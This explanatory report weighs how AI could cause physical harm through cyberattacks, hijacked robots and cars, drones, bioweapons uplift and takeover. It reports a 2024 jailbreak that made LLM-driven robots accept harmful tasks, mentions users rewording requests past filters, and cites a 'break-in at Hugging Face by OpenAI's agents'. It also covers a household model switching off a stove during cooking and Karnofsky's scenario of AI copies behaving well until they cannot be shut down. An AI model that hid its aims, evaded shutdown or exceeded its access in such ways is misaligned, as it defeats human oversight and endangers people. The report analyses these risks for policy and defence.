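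The London death also shows why official counts may be too low. Investigators can easily recognise a burn from an overheated boiler, but they have to review a patient's whole treatment to judge whether a faster test would have prevented the death. Many delayed diagnoses will never get such a review.

A cyberattack would need to keep the power off for days to cause deaths on the scale of the Texas storm. Attackers could do this by destroying equipment that takes months to replace, which requires the difficult later stages of an attack, or by disrupting many sites faster than engineers could restore them. *Time To Get Prepared?*, an alarmist blog post by Snyder, relays a scenario from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, in which 100 million Americans lose power for a week at a cost of $100 billion. GovAI considers smaller attacks more likely. The US grid is split into large regions,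 so one attack would not black out the whole country.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

AI can help both defenders and attackers find flaws in software. In August 2026, American researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis. AISI used frontier models to search its own research platform and fixed several faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Defenders can also use AI to investigate an attack. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that their AI system ranked in the top ten at one point in a 48-hour industrial security contest with more than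 1,000 teams.

These examples support the view that AI could eventually favour defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws before anyone else does. But defenders must also fix the flaws they find, and publishing a fix can help attackers, who may discover the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. *AI now hacks on its own* (YAC News, 2026) says that Google found an AI system turning such fixes into working attacks unaided. According to the NCSC, the time between a flaw's announcement and its first use in an attack had shrunk to days by 2025. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours.

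Equipment at waterworks and power stations is often harder to update than an office laptop. Operators may have to stop a machine to update its controller, and many lack the staff or money to test the change first. Some equipment is so old that its maker no longer issues fixes. Updating too quickly is also risky, and a hospital that installs every fix within hours could cause an outage itself. Adevărul reports that US officials have linked rushed updates to recent outages in Microsoft services, American air traffic and an internal network of the National Security Agency.

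Many utilities have not fixed simple weaknesses. Hammer cites a 2024 finding by the US Environmental Protection Agency that over 70% of the water systems inspected since September 2023 were violating basic federal security requirements. Attackers can guess a factory password without a frontier model, but AI lets them try far more targets. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. It found that the attacks exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities beyond those of ordinary hackers, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Snyder notes that US agencies warned in August of AI-generated attack scripts aimed at Siemens industrial controllers.

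AI probably does not explain the whole increase. Charl van der Walt of the security company Orange Cyberdefense told the Financial Times that his team had counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, and that the rise began before AI tools were widespread. His team had seen no fully automated attacks among the incidents it analysed. However, it had already counted about 7,500 cases in the first nine months of 2026.

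Developers can limit access to their most capable models, but not to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in AISI's tests of individual cyber tasks, leading open-weight models matched closed models from four to five months earlier, though they lagged further behind on the ranges. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level in cyberattacks during 2027. Any advantage defenders gain from early access may therefore last only months, while industrial equipment can stay in use for decades.

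The balance between attackers and defenders will probably differ from one organisation to another. A large software company can find and fix flaws quickly, but a small waterworks may have no computer specialist. A 2025 NCSC assessment called this a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. In June 2026 the agency's head said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known flaws in old technology in Britain's critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said that defenders would not win, although they could.

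Small utilities still have defences that do not depend on fixing software quickly. The NCSC advises organisations to remove unnecessary internet connections, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they cannot update or monitor. If a waterworks disconnects an old controller from the internet, staff can no longer run it from home and may have to drive in at night to turn a valve.

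## Robots, vehicles and armed drones

Robots, cars and drones can move towards a person, unlike fixed equipment such as a pump. To carry out a physical task with one, an AI system needs a network path to it, authority over its controls and a way to perceive the surroundings. The machine also needs power, maintenance and a body that can do the task.

Suppose a care home buys a humanoid robot to carry laundry, and the home's AI agent sends it orders over Wi-Fi. The agent's control is limited because the manufacturer lets customers choose the robot's destination but not the force in each joint. To hurt a particular resident, the agent would also need live camera images to find her, a charged battery and a robot strong enough to injure her. It would depend on a person to pick the robot up if it fell on the way.

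The machines differ greatly in what they can do once an AI system controls them. The figures below are typical values.

| Machine | Speed | Mass | Endurance | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | Walking pace | 35 to 80 kg | About two hours | Tens of thousands |
| Industrial robot arm | Fast, but only within reach of its base | Tens of kilograms to over a tonne | Unlimited on mains power | 5 million |
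| Car | Over 100 km/h | 1 to 2.5 tonnes | Several hours | Over a billion |
| Small attack drone | About 100 km/h | A few kilograms | Under half an hour | Millions made each year |
| Long-range attack drone | About 180 km/h | About 200 kg | Several hours | Thousands launched each month in 2025 |

A 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h has about 145,000 joules of kinetic energy, roughly 1,800 times as much as a 70 kg humanoid robot walking briskly. An industrial arm can crush a worker, but factories usually fence off large arms, and a switch on the gate stops the arm when someone enters. Attack drones are light, and most of the harm comes from the explosives they carry.

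### How reliably AI models control robots

Current models are much better at connecting to a robot than at moving things with it. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could use an off-the-shelf robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The model finished four preparatory tasks, such as connecting to the dog's camera, in under 10 minutes total. A team of employees who were not robotics experts had needed 181 minutes with an older Claude model's help, and a team without Claude had needed 361. Opus 4.7 then failed to fetch the ball. It could move the dog behind the ball but could not control the ball's path back. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog and approved each command, so the experiment did not test whether the model could break into the robot.

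*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, evaluated eight AI agents in simulation on 456 hard tasks, from assembling a fan to carrying groceries. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 33.6% of them using only the robot's own sensors. That rate understates the agent's general ability, because the researchers left out tasks they considered easy or that a weaker model had solved.

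Astra did far better when the simulation was less realistic. On the 391 tasks run both ways, its success rate rose from 30% to 77% when it could read the simulator's full state and restart without limit. In a separate set of runs, unlimited restarts alone raised the rate from 28% to 53%, while knowing the exact position of every object raised it to 45%. A real robot cannot restart after dropping a glass. An attacker with many robots could try many times, but each failure might alert an owner.

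People also keep moving while a model works out what to do. On 54 tasks that depended mostly on timing, Astra solved 23 when the simulation paused for it to think and 17 when it kept running. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4. Agents can partly make up for this delay by writing a program that reacts faster than they can. In a simulated football match, a few agents won after using a graphics processor to train their own controllers for two humanoid robots. None won under the same conditions with a hand-written walking program.

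Frontier vision-language models are better at planning robot tasks than at carrying them out. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) found that Astra completed 80.3% of planning tasks but only 41.8% of tasks that required controlling a robot's movements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on the movement tasks, at 47.8%. Some agents completed the early steps and then lost their grip on the object.

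An AI system can leave movement to a second model trained specifically for robots. *Body and Soul* (2026) compares a robot model from the Chinese company Xiaomi working alone with the same model under Astra's direction. On unfamiliar simulated tasks with several steps, Astra's direction raised the success rate from about 33% to 53%. Both arrangements failed in 43.8% of cases. When Xiaomi's model failed, it had often chosen the wrong object. In one test, it picked up a banana when told to move a chicken drumstick.

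Specialised models also work on real robots. Physical Intelligence reports in *π0.7* (2026) that its model often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had been trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. It folded shirts in 80% of attempts with a pair of robot arms it had not been trained to use for laundry. Experienced human operators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. The company ran these tests itself. The model at first needed a person to talk it through longer unfamiliar jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer.

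A success rate measured in one building may not hold in another. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation of household robots and connected appliances, the open-weight model Gemma passed 60.3% of a set of tasks in the main house but 42.0% in ten other homes. It took prohibited actions in 15 runs in the other homes and in none in the main house. Several times it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

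How well a robot does housework is an imperfect guide to how well it could attack someone. Wang and colleagues found that without the simulator's help, the agents' failure rate rose from 34% to 80% at assembling parts, but only from 23% to 35% at placing objects. Knocking into someone takes less precision than assembling a fan, but the robot still has to reach the person, and steps that moved the robot's body, such as walking, failed 45% of the time. At present, a person could usually escape a hijacked humanoid by leaving the room and shutting the door, although a frail resident in bed could not.

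### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, after factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots. Nearly half of these moved goods, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

Counts of humanoids vary widely. The federation recorded about 7,000 sales in 2025, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives more than twice as many. The federation counted only robots taller than 140 cm, which would exclude the popular G1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100 shipments and Counterpoint Research more than 22,000. Counterpoint's total for the first nine months of the year exceeded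 38,000, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Adding its 2025 figure gives a world fleet of roughly 54,000, if nearly all of those robots still work.

Few humanoids do the jobs people imagine. More than 60% of those Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or collecting data to train AI. Carmakers were testing humanoids in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per plant, a federation official said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many humanoids also need a remote human operator. In May 2026, the IFR said it did not expect mass adoption in factories or homes in the near or medium term.

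### Hijacking robots and cars

Security researchers have repeatedly taken over commercial robots. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several Unitree robot dogs and humanoids that gave an attacker within radio range full control. An infected robot could infect others nearby, such as those in the same warehouse, but the flaw gave no direct route to robots in other cities. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers.

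A flaw in a manufacturer's servers can expose many more machines. Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a games controller, and an AI coding tool helped him work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. In early 2026 he found that he could also reach about 7,000 of the machines in other people's homes and see through strangers' cameras. DJI closed the main flaw after learning of it. A vacuum cleaner is too small to do much harm, but a manufacturer could make the same mistake with a heavier robot.

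Research on cars shows that an attacker can reach a machine remotely without gaining full control of it. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile data connection. They cut the engine's power on a motorway and, at low speed, disabled the brakes. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the software, and the mobile carrier blocked the route they had used. In 2024 another group found a flaw in a Kia website that exposed millions of cars. Using only a car's number plate, they could locate, unlock and start it, but not steer or brake it. Kia fixed the flaw before they published it.

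An attacker may be able to misuse a robot that takes instructions from a language model by wording prompts carefully, without hacking the robot. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used such prompts to make three such systems, including a robot dog, accept harmful tasks that they would normally reject. This works only if the attacker can send the robot instructions. Separate limits on speed and force would still hold if the language model could not change them.

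### How many machines an attacker could use

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the number of machines available for an attack:

Usable machines = fleet size × share reachable remotely × share able to injure × share charged and running

This estimate assumes that an attacker can reach 2% of the fleet of 54,000 humanoids by breaking into each owner's network, that 20% are strong enough and close enough to people to injure someone, and that 25% are charged and running at any moment. The attacker could then use 54,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 54 robots to injure people. Only the fleet size rests on market data, and the three percentages are assumptions. Under these assumptions, the share of robots an attacker can reach limits the total most.

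An attacker could reach more robots by taking over a manufacturer's update system. If one manufacturer had built 30% of the fleet, close to the market share of the largest maker, AgiBot, in the third quarter of 2026, and its updates reached 90% of those robots, the attacker would reach 27% of the world's humanoids. The number of usable robots would rise from 54 to 729. The same attack could also raise the last share, because a malicious update could lie dormant until a robot was charged and working. If that share rose from 25% to 75%, the attacker could use 2,187 robots, though not all at the same moment.

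Manufacturers can make this harder by signing updates with a digital key, so that robots reject software from anyone else, and keeping the key off the network. They can also send each update to 1% of robots first. In the example, an update that misbehaved at once would give the attacker about seven usable robots before engineers stopped the release. But an update that stayed dormant during the trial could go unnoticed.

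The same calculation is more worrying for cars. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States and changed their driver-assistance software over the air. If a malicious update reached 90% of a fleet that size, and 5% of those cars were on the road at a given moment, the attacker would control 90,000 moving cars, provided the update could override the driver. It might not be able to, because many cars still have a physical link between the brake pedal and the brakes, a safeguard like the mixing valve.

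Driverless taxis have no driver who can brake, but there are far fewer of them than cars with drivers. In December 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator, recalled about 3,000 cars because a software error sometimes made them drive past stopped school buses. The error affected the whole fleet, but a single update could correct it.

### What armed drones do by themselves

Armed drones do not need the dexterity that robots lack. The most common type in Ukraine is the first-person-view drone, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. Ukrainian industry made about 2 million drones of all kinds in 2024. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the crew and the part of the front. Small drones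 still accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They are cheap enough for a crew to send several at one vehicle.

Many of the failures come from jamming, which drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone. Both armies now control some drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Jammers cannot affect the cable, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees.

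Another answer is to automate the last part of the flight. The pilot finds the target and marks it on the screen, and software steers the drone over the final few hundred metres even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. This estimate comes from the war, where crews choose their own missions, rather than from a controlled trial. The software can lose a target behind smoke or lock on to the wrong vehicle.

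People still do most of the work behind each drone flight. They decide where to search, identify the target, attach the explosive, replace batteries and check the damage. Software can reduce the number of people needed. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit used software from the company Swarmer to let small groups of drones decide among themselves when to strike. The unit needed three people for a mission that would otherwise have taken nine. They still chose the target area and authorised the attack.

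Long-range drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed fly for hours without a pilot, but most follow coordinates that a soldier enters before launch. They are effective mainly because they can be launched in large numbers. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys, and Ukraine said it had stopped 747 of them. Each drone can be used only once, so continued attacks require factories, imported motors and electronics, fuel, explosives and launch crews. An AI system that took over a drone unit's computers could use only the drones already armed, unless the crews kept loading more.

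Surprise can reduce the number of drones an attacker needs. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in lorries and launched them near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia. The Russian lorry drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. The operation took about 18 months to prepare. Human pilots flew the drones remotely, with software to take over if the signal failed.

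### Disputed reports of autonomous attacks

A weapon is autonomous in the strict sense if it selects and attacks a target that no person has chosen. Some weapons have been able to do this for decades within narrow limits. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives into any radar whose signal matches its instructions. A person chooses the area and the kind of radar, but doesn't need to know which radar the weapon will hit.

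Reports of drones that hunt people or vehicles in this way are harder to confirm. The best-known case comes from Libya in 2020. A panel of United Nations experts wrote in 2021 that drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had pursued retreating fighters and could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 was in autonomous mode during an attack or that it had killed anyone, though news outlets presented the case as the first killing by an autonomous drone. The manufacturer denied that its drone attacked without an operator's decision.

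Evidence from Ukraine has similar gaps. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had attacked Russian vehicles without human oversight on a small scale, but nobody outside the company confirmed the strikes. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets with an onboard AI computer. Captured hardware can help show what a drone can do, but to establish who or what chose the target in a particular strike, investigators would need the drone's records or its operator's account. The explosion usually destroys the records.

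## Biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons use a pathogen, such as a virus or bacterium, or a toxin from a living organism. Chemical weapons use manufactured poisons such as nerve gas. Somebody has to make and release either kind of weapon, because an AI system cannot send it over a network as it could send a command to a car. AI matters here mainly because it could make an attacker more capable.

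A chemical attack injures only the people the poison reaches, so an attacker needs more poison to hurt more people. Some pathogens spread from person to person, so a small release could start an epidemic. Writers who fear human extinction therefore concentrate on biological weapons.

### From intention to mass casualties

An attacker has to get through five stages, and failure at any of them usually ends the attack or makes it far less deadly.

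| Stage | What it mainly requires | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of agent | Knowledge | Explaining published research |
| Acquisition | Materials, money and access to suppliers | Planning, but it cannot supply the materials |
| Production | Hands-on skill, equipment and time | Suggesting why an experiment failed |
| Testing | Hands-on skill and a safe place to work | Interpreting results |
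| Release | Enough of a working substance, and people to handle it | Planning |

Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and struggle to write down, such as noticing from the look of a dish that something has gone wrong. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. A researcher has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change in the next one. A chatbot can suggest causes, but the researcher has to describe the problem correctly and fix it.

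The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed all five stages with a chemical weapon. In 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The cult had trained chemists, a lot of money and its own production plant, but its sarin was impure and crudely released, and its attempts to use biological weapons had failed. Better advice might have corrected some of those faults, but the cult would still have needed the money for the plant.

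### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups by chance, so that the groups would differ only in the help they received. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the frontier models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the filters that normally stop dangerous biology questions.

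The participants worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless stand-ins for a dangerous virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

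Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even made success slightly less likely. The AI group did get further on average, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members succeeded.

Participants without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it grew less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like.

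### How small gains could add up

Modest help with every step of an attack could greatly increase its overall chance of success. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. An attacker would complete all five about 3% of the time (0.5^5). If AI raised each chance to 70%, the attacker would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7^5), more than five times as often.

The trial does not show such a gain. The 1.4 is an uncertain estimate, and at the bottom of its interval the chance of success would fall to 37% at each step and to less than 1% for the whole chain. Hong and colleagues also estimated an effect of 1.32 on the three core tasks together, and that interval includes no effect too. Multiplying three gains of 1.4 would have given about 2.7.

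Real steps are also not independent. A careful person tends to do well at several of them, and one very hard step can hold back almost everyone, even if they get better at the easier ones. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, join the separate tasks into one project or release anything. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in its post *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that a larger sample would be needed to measure the effect on the whole sequence precisely.

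### Why newer models could differ

Models of the same generation looked far more dangerous when tested on a computer. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's senior authors, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes another experiment, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. That multiple comes from a low base, since the blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives the accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it.

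People using an AI model perform much worse than the model does alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI averaged 28%, Hindustan Times reports. The latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

Whether better models would change the laboratory result depends partly on why the novices failed. Better models would help little if the cause was poor manual skill. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the think tank RAND examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

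Agents could also do some of the computer work themselves instead of explaining it to a novice. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), every agent tested beat the median human expert on three biology tasks that require software skills.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either the company's new model, Beam, or the existing model Kimi K3. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

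METR's post recommends a large trial about every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for an AI company, but four new frontier models came out while it ran. A developer that waits for a result before each release would always be late, so the post advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

### Where sceptics and worried experts disagree

Sceptics can point out that attacks of this kind are very rare, although much of the relevant science was published decades ago. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, says that most people do not want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely have the necessary expertise and resources. Aum Shinrikyo had both and still failed with biological weapons. If attackers are held back by a lack of materials, money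 and practical skill, better information from AI will not change much.

Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He fears that AI will make malicious people of average ability capable of an attack, and that there will be so many of them that someone will eventually carry one out. With a contagious pathogen, one successful attack could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Jasper Götting of SecureBio adds that typing a question and getting a complete answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

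The trial also gives worried experts some support. Five novices completed the core tasks without AI, which suggests that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many people assumed, at least once someone has provided the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that trained biologists may gain more from AI than beginners because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. The trial did not include trained biologists, so testing this argument would require one that does.

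Some experts worry more about AI models trained on DNA than about chatbots. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford University, says models such as Claude have a relatively limited effect at present but expects biology models to change this, according to *New York Times*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of an analysis in that newspaper. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have already used biology models to design complete virus genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people. Researchers can quickly see whether such a virus kills bacteria in a dish, but finding out whether a new human virus spreads would be much harder, so testing remains a serious obstacle to new weapons.

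For novices using 2025 models, the evidence favours the sceptics. We can infer much less from it about trained people using 2026 models, and almost nothing about a state laboratory.

All these arguments concern people misusing AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, buying materials for one or releasing a pathogen. A rogue AI would have to go through the same five stages as a human attacker and would also have to find people or machines to do the laboratory work.

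### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about their models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the policy summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely rare specialists needed to design and use a new weapon.

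Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its *Transparency Hub* lists the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 under CB-1 as well, with the same protections. A company may treat a model this way, and apply the stricter protections, because it cannot rule out the danger, even if it has not shown that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5, a more capable model from June 2026, had not reached CB-2, but its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The card adds that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources.

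OpenAI uses a similar scale. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons*). In July 2025, OpenAI applied this level to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice in this way. It treated GPT-5 and later models the same way. The next level, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

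The companies write the thresholds, choose most of the tests and decide what the results mean, even though a finding of danger can delay their own products. Anthropic has changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording seems to require a more capable model.

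Outsiders can check some of this work. OpenAI says it consults government testers in the United States and Britain. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence behind Anthropic's decision that a later Mythos model had not reached CB-2, and noted that the decision depended on labour-intensive tests. Such tests are slow to repeat for every new model. Outside reviewers also see only what the company publishes, and a company has good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker.

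### Safeguards on the models

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations for signs of weapons work and block the ones they flag. Staff review suspicious accounts and can suspend them or contact the police. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have trusted access programmes for biologists who need answers that the classifiers would block. These programmes check who a user is before unlocking more advanced abilities.

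These measures have stopped some requests. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several people who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. The requests apparently came from state laboratories abroad, according to enikos.gr. The users' intent is unproven, since a laboratory studying a disease to treat it may ask many of the same questions.

Because of that overlap, tightening a filter to block more dangerous answers also obstructs vaccine research. Determined users can also reword a request until a model complies, and some militants already use chatbots despite the companies' rules. University of Cambridge research described in The Irish Times found that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had used several AI tools, partly to design explosive devices. The companies' filters do not cover open-weight models, and users can remove any protections built into those models.

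Britain is trying to get governments and AI developers to work together on biological risks from AI. In November 2026 it set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon and to speed up medical research.

### Checks on DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which gives those companies a chance to stop an attacker from obtaining it. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the process from a supplier's side. The company compares each order with known sequences from pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Checks cost money and delay orders, so a supplier can win business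 by skipping them.

AI could weaken biosecurity screening that relies on resemblance to known threats. A Microsoft-led team tested this in Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The team used AI protein-design software to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The screening tools could not reliably detect the variants.

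The team then spent ten months working discreetly on a repair and distributed it to DNA companies around the world before publishing its findings, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. The repaired tools caught far more, but not all, of the variants likely to keep their harmful function. The team ran the whole experiment on computers and made none of the proteins, so it could not say how many would have been toxic.

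In the United States, these checks were voluntary until recently. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nuclear and biological security nonprofit NTI, sets out the main requirements. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with tools that NIST has tested, and report suspicious ones. New laboratory machines that print DNA must not run a job until an approved screening tool has authorised it. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

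It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is its largest gap. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend checks to them, but neither had become law by mid-November. Support for a legal requirement is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of companies that make DNA.

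American rules also apply only within the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. Suppliers that don't want American customers would not have this incentive.

Even a complete system of DNA checks would not stop chemical weapons, for which governments rely on controls over certain chemicals and on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that people can also alter pathogens without ordering new DNA. She considers the checks necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic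 as well as after an attack.

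## Whether AI could defeat states or kill everyone

An AI system that combined several ways of causing harm could overcome some of the obstacles to each. For example, it could hire people for work that robots cannot do, or use a cyberattack to delay the response to an epidemic. Some researchers argue that enough capable AI systems acting together could defeat every government. Others doubt that AI could gain that much power before people stopped it.

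Public debate often confuses the defeat of states with human extinction, although a defeated population might one day regain its freedom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people in the field use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or people's loss of control over society. Two people who give the same number may therefore disagree about whether anyone would survive.

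### The argument from numbers

In his post on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. He imagines a system that can do anything a skilled person can do remotely from a computer. Training it would take far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 calculations and that each copy needs 10^14 calculations per second:

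10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers could therefore run roughly 300 million copies of the AI for a year, more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed computing requirements. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the total would fall from 300 million to 30 million. The copies would also start out in data centres that people own and can switch off, and they would be equivalent to remote workers, not soldiers. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of shutdown would make a takeover harder, so his argument relies on the AI systems waiting until people can no longer shut them down.

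In his scenario, companies spread AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and armed forces may let it operate drones and aircraft. The AI systems mostly behave well, much as people planning a revolution avoid attacking before they could win. A few are caught stealing or exploiting security flaws, but people keep using AI. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 resembles these incidents, though it does not show that any system was waiting for a chance to take over.

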